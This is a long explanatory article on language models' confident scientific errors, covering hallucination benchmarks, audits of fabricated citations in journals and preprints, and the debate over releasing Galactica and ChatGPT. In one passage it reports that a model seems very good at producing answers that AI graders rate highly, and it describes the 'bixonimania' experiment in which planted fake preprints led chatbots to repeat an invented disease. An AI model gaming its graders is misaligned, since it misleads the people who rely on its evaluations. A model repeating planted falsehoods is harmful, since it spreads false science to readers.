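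The bigger change therefore has to come in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions will always be unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

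OpenAI was slow to act on its researchers' diagnosis. GPT-5.5, released seven months after the 2025 paper, had the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience at the time, 57 per cent, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026). The company then made real progress. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 92 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the improvement had not reduced accuracy. (GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 per cent is for the revised questions, so it doesn't show that the newer model is worse.)

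At least one prominent ranking now rewards models for abstaining. Artificial Analysis bases 10 per cent of its index on AA-Omniscience accuracy and another 5 per cent on avoiding hallucination. A model that guessed wrongly on every question it couldn't answer would lose all of that 5 per cent and would have to raise its accuracy by 50 percentage points to make up for it. Other tests in the index, such as a set of hard physics problems, still score only whether the answer is right.

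### Invented citations, and what search can fix

The best-known figures on invented citations come from *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024). Without a search tool, OpenAI's GPT-4o made up 78 to 90 per cent of its citations when asked to cite recent literature in fields such as computer science and biomedicine. OpenScholar, the paper's own much smaller model, cited papers about as accurately as human experts did. The GPT-4o figures are out of date, because developers have replaced it and commonly give its successors a search tool, but the result is still good evidence that searching makes citations more accurate.

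A separate program ranks the passages that OpenScholar finds. The model drafts an answer from the best ones, writes up to three comments on its draft, and revises it, searching again if a comment identifies a gap. It then checks that every claim needing a citation has one. Sixteen scientists compared the results with answers written by other experts, who spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time when GPT-4o did the writing within the same system. They preferred the answers GPT-4o wrote on its own about 32 per cent of the time.

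Search mostly prevents models from citing papers that don't exist, since they can copy references from documents they have found. It is less effective at preventing citations to real papers that don't support the claim. OpenScholar's last step could in principle make this second problem worse, because the model looks through its retrieved passages for a citation to attach to any claim that lacks one. A reader who clicks on the link will find a real paper and may not read far enough to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

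A search can also miss most of the relevant literature. Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, had a model generate search terms from a paper's abstract, then checked how many of the paper's real references appeared among the top 100 results. The best method found 9.8 per cent of them. The test was harsh, because several papers can often support the same point and an abstract gives little to search with. But an answer built on such a search could cite only real papers and still misrepresent what a field believes. When the model wrote the review, planning where to cite each paper reduced invented references by 18 to 26 per cent compared with simpler methods, which still left many, even though the model had the abstracts.

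Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained on accuracy scores still does better by making up an answer. Search also can't prevent calculation mistakes.

### Conclusions broader than the study

A model can misreport a scientific paper even when it has been given the text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They checked whether the summaries extended a result about the people studied to a whole group, changed a past-tense finding to the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

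DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

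Asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries more likely to contain a broad conclusion. Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained one. ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one in 65 cases after a plain request, and in 80 cases after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Perhaps the word "accurate" makes the models sound more definite, but the study can't show whether that is the reason.

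These percentages measure how often summaries broadened their sources' claims, not how often they made false statements. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as broadening, although many readers would hardly notice the difference, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. Broadening matters more if a doctor reads "patients should take this drug" in a summary of a trial whose authors had avoided recommending it. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its numbers can't be applied to the models of late 2026. Its method would still suit a pre-release test well, because testers can compare each summary directly with its source.

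### Faulty reasoning and analysis

Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the main tests of scientific analysis, contains 70 research tasks that experts in fields from biology to engineering wrote and reviewed. A model works at a computer terminal, and automatic tests check its output. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on this benchmark and comes second to Claude Fable 5.2 on CritPt, a benchmark of hard physics problems.

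Like GPT-Rosalind-6's scores, a success rate on Terminal-Bench-Science doesn't separate obvious failures from confident false results. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. Scientific benchmarks could adopt the same rule and publish the number of confident failures separately.

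BullshitBench tests for a narrower weakness, which is accepting questions that make no sense. Its 100 questions sound plausible and cover five fields, including physics and medicine. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45 per cent of them, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, to about 35 per cent. With only 100 questions, chance could explain part of that gap. Peter Gostev, who published the results, thinks reasoning models often use their extra reasoning time to rationalise the nonsense. More reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will question a bad premise, which Galactica also failed to do.

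### What a longer test would catch

Testers can find common errors quickly. In a hypothetical example, ten specialists each check 30 answers a day. The table shows their chance of finding a particular error at least once, assuming they ask questions like those of real users and recognise the error.

| Length of test | Answers checked | Error in 1 of 1,000 answers | Error in 1 of 100,000 answers |
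|---|---|---|---|
| 2 working days | 600 | 45% | 0.6% |
| 20 working days | 6,000 | Over 99% | 6% |
| 120 working days (about six months) | 36,000 | Practically 100% | 30% |

A month of testing is far better than two days for finding moderately frequent errors, but even six months will probably miss the rare ones. If the public asks the model a million scientific questions a day after release, an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers will appear about ten times on the first day.

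Both of the example's assumptions are generous. Specialists are scarce and tend to know only their own field. Experts writing model answers for OpenScholar's tests needed about an hour for each, and the 208 answers covered just four disciplines. Testers get around this by using short questions and an AI marker, which works when the marker has the correct answer to compare with but is riskier for a long literature review. Kalai and colleagues warn that AI markers sometimes accept a wrong but confident answer as correct. Models can also learn to produce answers that AI markers rate highly, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at this, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

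Test questions also tend to be clearer than the ones researchers ask. Jackson and colleagues had to remove ambiguous questions to mark the answers fairly, but researchers often ask such questions because they don't yet understand the problem. Good results on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 38 points lower than its predecessor's. But in a fact-checking test by The Decoder's editors, described in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the model verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than its predecessor had. The test was early and informal, but a newsroom choosing a fact-checking tool would have been right to give it more weight than the benchmark.

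### Leaked questions and finished products

A test loses its value if its questions get into the training data, because a model can then reproduce answers that it couldn't have worked out. Testers try to prevent this by keeping questions secret, although outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60 per cent of its index to tests with private questions or answers. It also compared 86 models' scores on public and private AA-Omniscience questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so leaks don't seem to have distorted that test much.

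Agarwal and colleagues instead built their test from papers published in the latest month, which existing models could not have been trained on. Such a test soon goes out of date, so testers would have to collect new papers for every release. The papers in this test appeared in August and December 2023, and any current model may have been trained on them.

Testers can also examine the wrong version of a model. A base model's error rate is a poor guide to how often the assistant built from it will err. The finished product adds instructions, filters, search tools and settings, which can all change the answers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives an extreme example from a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with one piece of software around it and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software.

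Temperature settings also affect scientific summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, the value Galactica's demo used. Summaries from the chatbots' public websites were about as bad as those from models set to 0.7. A developer that tested only at 0, the most repeatable setting, could honestly report a much better result than its users would get.

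More time before release would let a developer test the finished product after every late change and repeat the tests with search on and off. It would also let outside specialists write new questions to replace existing benchmarks.

### What only use reveals

Some errors depend on how people use a model, which testers can't fully predict. Galactica's developers tested it on short answers, but visitors asked it for whole articles. GPT-6.2 Astra came near the top of the rankings in November, but thezvi collected mostly negative reactions from its users, many of whom found that it misjudged what they wanted. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with. These complaints were about general use, but a scientist who gets a correct analysis of the wrong question has the same problem.

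Developers can build new tests from user reports. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. According to bb.lv, the new model's individual statements were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but factual errors in its answers fell by only 3 per cent. This may be because GPT-5.5 made more statements per answer. OpenAI noted that these conversations were unusually difficult and did not represent ordinary use.

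To find the errors that users miss, a developer would have to draw a random sample of scientific answers after release, with users' permission, and pay specialists to check them whether or not anyone had complained. This would show how often the product is wrong on the questions scientists actually ask, which benchmarks can't measure. A developer could start while only a small group had access, and use the result to decide whether to give more people access.

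## What have confident errors done to research?

When Meta released Galactica in 2022, critics predicted that such models would flood science with false work that looked plausible. This prediction is easiest to test on references, because researchers can check whether a cited paper exists. Invented references have become much more common since 2023, in both journals and preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), but they still make up less than 1 per cent of references in most of the collections checked. False findings would matter more, but nobody seems to have a comparable count of them.

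### Counting papers that don't exist

The largest audit of medical papers, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered almost 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. It checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one record in an index of medical papers. Software compared each reference with the record its identifier led to and filtered out formatting differences, partly with a language model. It then searched four databases for the remaining titles. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if no database had its title.

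The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the software's precision at 91 per cent, so about one flag in eleven was a false alarm. Their check did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed, but there must have been many. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier.

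Searching by title avoids this problem but creates another, because software also fails to find real works that are obscure or that it has misread. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, therefore didn't try to label individual references. They searched for 111 million references from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central, and measured what share had no match before language models came into wide use. They attributed only the rise above that share to hallucination. In simplified form, if $N_t$ is the number of references in a month, $u_t$ the unmatched share and $u_0$ the earlier share, the estimate is

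$$H_t=N_t\,(u_t-u_0)$$

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91 per cent on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. Their method has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, but it would overestimate the number if ordinary mismatches had become more common after 2022, for instance because authors cited more obscure sources.

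Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate for biomedical papers in late 2025 that is about 20 times the *Lancet* audit's rate per checked reference. Much of the gap probably comes from the identifiers. The 4,046 is best read as a minimum, and the 146,932 as an estimate that depends on the baseline being stable.

Conference papers are easier to check by hand, and doing so has shown how unreliable automatic checks are. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) ran software over 17,842 papers from three series of language-processing conferences. They could confirm an invented reference in only 295 of the 2,950 papers it flagged, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms. The software did much better on papers with at least four suspicious references, and about three quarters of those papers had a confirmed invented reference. The number of papers with confirmed invented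 references rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28 per cent) to 275 in 2025 (2.59 per cent).

Counts also vary with the definition. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, or about 1 per cent. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) repeats that count. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one NeurIPS paper in twenty, but its count includes real papers cited with a substantially wrong list of authors. Those citations are sloppy, and a model may well have produced them, but the reader can still find the papers.

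Smaller audits found the same trend. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references by hand. At the field's main American symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes another count, GhostCite, which found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07 per cent of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. In GhostCite's survey of 97 researchers, 41.5 per cent said they copied reference entries without checking them, which may explain some of these citations.

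### Why journals can't just run a checker

Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers for about four cents each. Every journal could afford to check its references at that price, but someone would then have to deal with the false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of these and found problems in the other 33, such as an incorrect title or a dead link.

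| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Russinovich and colleagues built RefChecker for their audit. At the rate in the table, it would wrongly flag about 20 references in a paper with 40 correct ones. The test was small, and some of the errors came from extracting references from PDF files, so the tool might do better at a journal that receives references in a cleaner format. Still, an editor could not reject papers based on these flags alone.

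ACL 2026, a large conference on language processing, rejected more than 100 papers that had already passed peer review because they cited work that didn't exist (*Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, ACL, 2026). The organisers used software to find these papers and had people confirm every flag. They later decided that the authors would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

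Some of those authors may have done sound research. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post about the NeurIPS cases, discusses what a reader can infer about the rest of a paper from one hallucinated reference. Such a reference shows that nobody checked it, which is a reason to look harder at the paper, but it doesn't show that the experiment was wrong. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two such references. At the other extreme, CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 checked references were made up, so a reader has little reason to trust anything in it. Each made-up reference fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists.

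Existing checks catch only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found a hallucination rate of 2.2 per cent by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But an estimated 78.8 per cent of the non-existent citations still passed moderation. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication, and 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Some of these may have been real works missing from the databases, which editors had no reason to remove.

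Publishers rarely correct papers with fabricated references after publication. When the *Lancet* audit ended, they had not responded to 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, fears that the references will end up in the guidelines doctors follow. Guidelines often rely on review articles, which had a fabrication rate 57 per cent higher than that of other papers. The audit did not trace a fabricated reference to a treatment decision, so harm to patients is a reasonable fear but has not been measured.

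### A student's paper and an invented disease

Invented references can seldom be traced to a model, but Retraction Watch reports a case where the link is fairly clear. A high school student in Massachusetts wrote a paper on how biased algorithms in the drug industry can worsen inequities in health care. The student used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and did not verify the references. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the paper in September. After investigating concerns that several references didn't exist, the journal retracted it the following May, so readers could have relied on it for about eight months.

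Inexperience helps to explain this case. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv authors who cited non-existent work had 62 per cent fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. But experts can end up with fake citations too. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app he was using to polish his own paper had inserted one. The citation got through several layers of review before an editor noticed it.

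A Swedish team tested whether errors can also pass in the other direction, from false papers into language models. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her colleagues made up bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. According to the newsletter aicentral, they posted two preprints under the name of an invented researcher at "Asteria Horizon University" in Nova City, California. Within months, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity presented the disease as real. Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition".

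Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints as genuine in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which retracted their paper on 30 March 2026. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* also quotes a researcher who found that models hallucinate more when a text looks professional and reads like a doctor's writing. If so, the format of a scientific paper helps deceive models as well as people.

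The experiment shows that models repeated a planted falsehood and that scientists cited it, but not that the scientists learned of it from a model. They cited the preprints, which they could have found with an ordinary search. People wrote the false claim, so the hoax doesn't test whether models invent bad science, only whether they repeat it.

Invented references can also start to look real once published papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, that exist only because other papers cite them. An author who looks up a false reference may therefore find it listed there. Developers also train new models on many of the same open papers, so a later model may learn the false reference as fact.

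### More papers and less time to read them

The critics expected a flood, and the number of papers has risen. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris wrote that there used to be an obvious practical limit on how fast people could produce papers, and that AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which it calls a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

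Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen more without it. October is also a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent. A limit on each person can't do much about growth that comes from more people submitting.

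None of these figures measures error. A paper written quickly with AI can be correct, and many good papers may exist only because a model helped someone write in a second language or finish an analysis. If submissions double while the share of invented references stays the same, the number of invented references doubles, but a reader who opens a paper at random is no more likely to find one. The evidence that the literature has become less reliable is the rise in the share of invented references, which Zhao and colleagues measured separately from volume.

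It's also easy to miscount papers. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, the mathematician Peter Woit (2026) reported that the number of January papers in one area of theoretical physics had risen from 659 to 1,137 in a year. A commenter pointed out that the search had probably used the date of each paper's latest revision. The rise by original submission date was from 544 to 617, or 13 per cent.

A high volume of submissions can still increase error indirectly, by taking up reviewers' time. Sakai and colleagues write that language-processing conferences have had to accept less qualified reviewers, who must often judge many papers on unfamiliar topics. Conferences may reject a late reviewer's own submissions, which encourages reviewers to finish on time rather than look up references.

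arXiv also punishes errors directly. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked model output risk a year's suspension. The server's scientific director wants "incontrovertible evidence" first, such as a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This rule deals with carelessness that anyone can prove. It won't catch a false result with genuine references.

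### Benefits that people can check

Output is the simplest measure of benefit, but it has the same weakness as a measure of harm. Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which language models made researchers more productive. In their own data, researchers who cited non-existent papers used to publish much less than similar researchers but had caught up by 2025. Publishing more helps a researcher's career but may not help science. The rise in their output could also partly reflect chance, since someone who writes more papers has more opportunities to include a bad reference.

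Mathematics gives better evidence, because other people can establish that a result is right. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps *F* that polynomials define. It held that if a determinant made from the map's derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can always reverse *F*. To refute it, a mathematician needs a map with two properties:

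$$\det\left(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\right)=\text{a nonzero constant},\qquad F(a)=F(b)\ \text{ for some } a\neq b$$

The second property means that the map sends two different points to the same place, so the starting point can't be determined from the result. Mathematicians had tried for decades to find such a map without success, but anyone with algebra software can check one. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

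People need more help to check longer proofs. In September, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof, using software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, however confidently the model wrote it. The agents presumably made many mistakes, which used computing time but could not get into the final result. People still have to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the theorem they care about, but the statement is much shorter than the proof. Mathematicians dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves for the method, but this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

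An invented example shows how much the ease of checking matters, even when the model is equally unreliable. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 50 are false. If each check takes one minute and catches 99 per cent of errors, a person can check everything in about 17 hours and will probably miss one error at most. If each check takes an hour and catches 70 per cent, the work takes 1,000 hours and leaves 15 errors. Most people would skip the hour-long checks and keep all 50 errors.

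References should be among the easiest things to check, since looking up a title takes a minute. Made-up references became a problem because authors didn't look them up and reviewers assumed that they had. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for a claim that isn't in it is more common and harder to detect. To find that error, a checker has to read the paper. A false claim about an experiment can take even more work to check, because somebody may have to repeat the experiment.

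On the evidence so far, the benefit to mathematics looks larger than the harm from invented references. Solving a problem that nobody had been able to solve is very valuable, while a bad reference in an otherwise sound paper usually wastes a few minutes. But this comparison is biased in the models' favor, because people have measured the benefits and harms that are easiest to check, and the most harmful errors are likely to be among those that are hard to check. We can also conclude little from it about medicine, where a false claim can do far more damage and no proof checker exists.

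### What nobody can attribute

None of the large audits can show which program produced a given reference, or whether a program did. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* audit could not determine the cause. Topaz and colleagues found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and in 2025 the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues add that an author may copy a bad entry from a search engine or a reference manager without using a language model.

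The case that language models caused most of the rise is still strong. The rate was flat until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references on arXiv in the fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, which fits both the delay before papers written with ChatGPT's help reached journals and the arrival of AI tools that search for sources.

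Most of these errors probably came from general chatbots rather than models built for science, because far more people use them. The invented references are therefore weak evidence on whether Meta was right to withdraw Galactica, or whether OpenAI is right to restrict GPT-Rosalind. They are better evidence about ChatGPT and its competitors, which their developers opened to everyone.

They don't show what a slower release would have achieved either. Zhao and colleagues compared the present with the years before these models, and nobody has observed what would have happened if developers had tested chatbots for another year first. Invented references kept increasing through 2025 although the models were improving and could search the web, which can happen when use grows faster than accuracy. If a model invents half as many references per user but three times as many people rely on it, the total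 still rises by 50 per cent. The latest large count stops in February 2026, so it doesn't capture any effect of the models of late 2026. An extra year might have given journals time to set up reference checks before they needed them, or it might only have delayed the same rise by a year.

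## Should a model that makes confident scientific errors be released?

People argue this question from principle, from small experiments, and from what happened in November 2022, because counts of invented references can't settle it. Meta's Galactica and OpenAI's ChatGPT came out two weeks apart that month. Both made confident scientific errors, but the public treated them very differently.

### A paper, a file, a demo and a product

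Yann LeCun of Meta and Michael Black, the Max Planck director who had tested Galactica on subjects he knew, were still arguing about the model in August 2024. In *Who killed Galactica*, Naik (2024) reports that LeCun accused Black and two other critics of killing it. Black replied that LeCun had killed it himself by telling people it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

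According to The Decoder, LeCun defended Galactica in 2022 as a demo rather than a finished product, and as a convenience much like driver assistance in a car. By 2024, Black, one of Galactica's harshest critics, objected mainly to the web page. He asked whether the public sees the difference between a demo and a finished product when Meta puts up a slick website and promotes it heavily. But he thought Meta was right to take the demo down and leave the weights available for research, because this made Galactica a research prototype again.

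An argument for releasing a model in one form can fail for another:

| What the developer releases | Who mostly uses it | Best reason to release it | Best reason to hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper | Researchers | Others can check the claims and build on the method | Rivals can copy the method |
| The weights | People with the hardware and skill to run them | Outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission | The developer can't recall or correct them |
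| A demo | Anyone who is curious | Many people look for faults at once | Visitors may mistake it for a finished service |
| A product | People with work to do | It is useful, and sales can pay for improvements | Its errors get into real work |

False output is a much better reason to withhold a product than a paper, since the few samples in the paper are hardly a reason to withhold it.

### What the public can find that a developer can't

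OpenAI has made the fullest case for releasing models to the public early. It argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that developers need a tight feedback loop. It later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) asked users to report problems it didn't already know about, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

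Galactica's demo gives this argument some support. Eight people can't be specialists in every science, and visitors found many kinds of failures in two days. Meta defended the release by saying it had produced feedback for improving later outputs (Fortune, 2023).

Meta and OpenAI already knew about their models' main fault, which was making confident errors. Meta had described it in its paper, and OpenAI listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers first among ChatGPT's limitations in its post. OpenAI explained that this was hard to fix because its reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and a model trained to be more cautious declined questions it could have answered. The people who wrote example answers also used their own knowledge, which could train the model to state things it hadn't learned.

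A developer can't justify a public release as a way to discover a fault it has already described. It might still want to know how often the fault occurs, but that takes surprisingly few people. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

randomly chosen answers. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the margin is 2 percentage points, *n* is about 864, so a hundred scientists could do the work by checking nine answers each. A public demo is more useful for finding rare errors and unexpected uses.

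OpenAI now describes its caution over GPT-2 as "outsized". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objects in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that GPT-2's staged release already followed the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends. Brundage seems right. Learning from use is a reason to release a model in steps, but the first step doesn't have to include everyone. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it says it may limit some future systems to trusted users.

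### Who gets to use the model

Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica project, told Lambert that everyone should have a stake in the future and that open models give people one. This argument for openness doesn't depend on finding faults. OpenAI made a related argument in July 2026, after delaying GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. According to DW, the company said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default. The objection is fair, though a little awkward coming from a company that vets the users of its own biology model.

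One objection to a public demo is that equal access to false information isn't much of a benefit, and that the people least able to check an answer gain the least from it. But withholding a demo is also unfair to some people. When Meta closed Galactica's demo and left the weights online, well-equipped laboratories could go on using the largest version, which was too big for a doctoral student's laptop. Free accounts on Meta's servers for anyone doing research would have addressed both concerns better than either a public demo or downloadable weights.

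### Seconds to write, hours to check

LeCun's comparison with driver assistance implies that the scientist stays in charge and corrects the mistakes. The TechTalks blog post *Three key takeaways from Meta's Galactica AI* (2022) defended Galactica on similar grounds. It pointed out that programmers get real value from GitHub Copilot's code suggestions despite its errors, and argued that a model like Galactica could complement Google Scholar with the right interface and safeguards.

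The comparison with code is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can run a suggested line and often see at once that it fails, while someone who pastes a false sentence about a protein into a draft gets no such warning. Two academics wrote in The Conversation that a summary is no use as an explanation if only an expert can check it. They thought Galactica could at best be a fancy autocomplete for people who already knew their field.

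Meta had also invited other uses. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, LeCun said that the demo wasn't meant for the quick trials people were posting. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that, in that case, its home page shouldn't have asked visitors to submit titles for encyclopedia articles.

Even for experts, checking a model's scientific writing takes much longer than generating it. Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to write a passage with ten factual claims, each with a reference. Looking up the ten titles at a minute each takes ten minutes, or 30 times as long. Reading each cited paper for half an hour to see whether it supports the claim takes five hours, or 900 times as long. Unless the author does this once before publishing, every careful reader has to do it, and 20 such readers would spend 100 hours in total.

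This asymmetry is older than language models. The programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Language models made the asymmetry worse because they let people produce plausible scientific prose with almost no effort. Software has since made some of the checking easy too, especially looking up titles. A model can also read the ten papers, but somebody must then decide how far to trust its reading.

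Black warned in 2022 that Galactica's errors "sounded right and authoritative". He predicted that such text would slip into real submissions and be hard to detect, and that later papers would copy its false citations. He also thought a notice about hallucinations wouldn't be enough. His predictions about citations have largely come true, though less often than his talk of an era of "deep scientific fakes" suggested.

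### Answers without sources

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her colleague Chirag Shah objected to using language models as search engines in March 2022, eight months before Galactica. They argued that searching for information is a social activity that depends on context, and that people need several ways to explore and make sense of what they find. For example, someone who searches for a drug's side effects may see that the manufacturer, a regulator and a patients' forum disagree, and learn that the question is unsettled. A single fluent paragraph can hide that disagreement even if every sentence in it is true.

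Bender also made a broader claim about Galactica, that language models have no access to truth, only information about how word forms are distributed. This claim has held up poorly, since models now write proofs that computers verify, and many can search for documents and quote them. But the objection about sources doesn't depend on this claim.

Developers have partly answered that objection by adding links to their models' answers. These links help readers who open them but may mislead those who don't. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes an experiment with 4,927 people where reference links made readers trust AI-written search answers more, even when the links were wrong.

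In 2024 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute called the broader problem *careless speech*, meaning speech that isn't intended to deceive but is produced with too little care for whether it is true. They were more concerned with answers that are slightly wrong, oversimplified or too certain than with spectacular blunders. Few people notice these subtler errors and nobody is to blame for most of them, so they can build up and damage science, education and public debate. They proposed that providers should have a legal duty to make their models truthful.

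The usual objection is that somebody would then have to decide what is true. They wanted this decided through open, democratic processes rather than by the companies alone. That would be difficult for disputed questions in nutrition, for example, but not for whether a paper exists. Developers could still release models under their proposal, but would have to take more care with them. Their argument applies much more to a chatbot that millions of people use every day than to a demo that lasted two days.

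### Had the feared misuse happened?

LeCun's best argument in 2022 was that people had worried about the misuse of language models for years and it largely hadn't happened. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, reported this argument in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. The Decoder similarly observed at the time that models as powerful as GPT-3 had become freely available without the expected flood of fake news.

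This was a fair description of 2022, but it was weaker evidence about Galactica. Earlier fears were about people who meant harm, while Black worried about honest scientists in a hurry. Few scientists had used a language model to write papers by then, so the absence of damage showed little about what would happen when many did.

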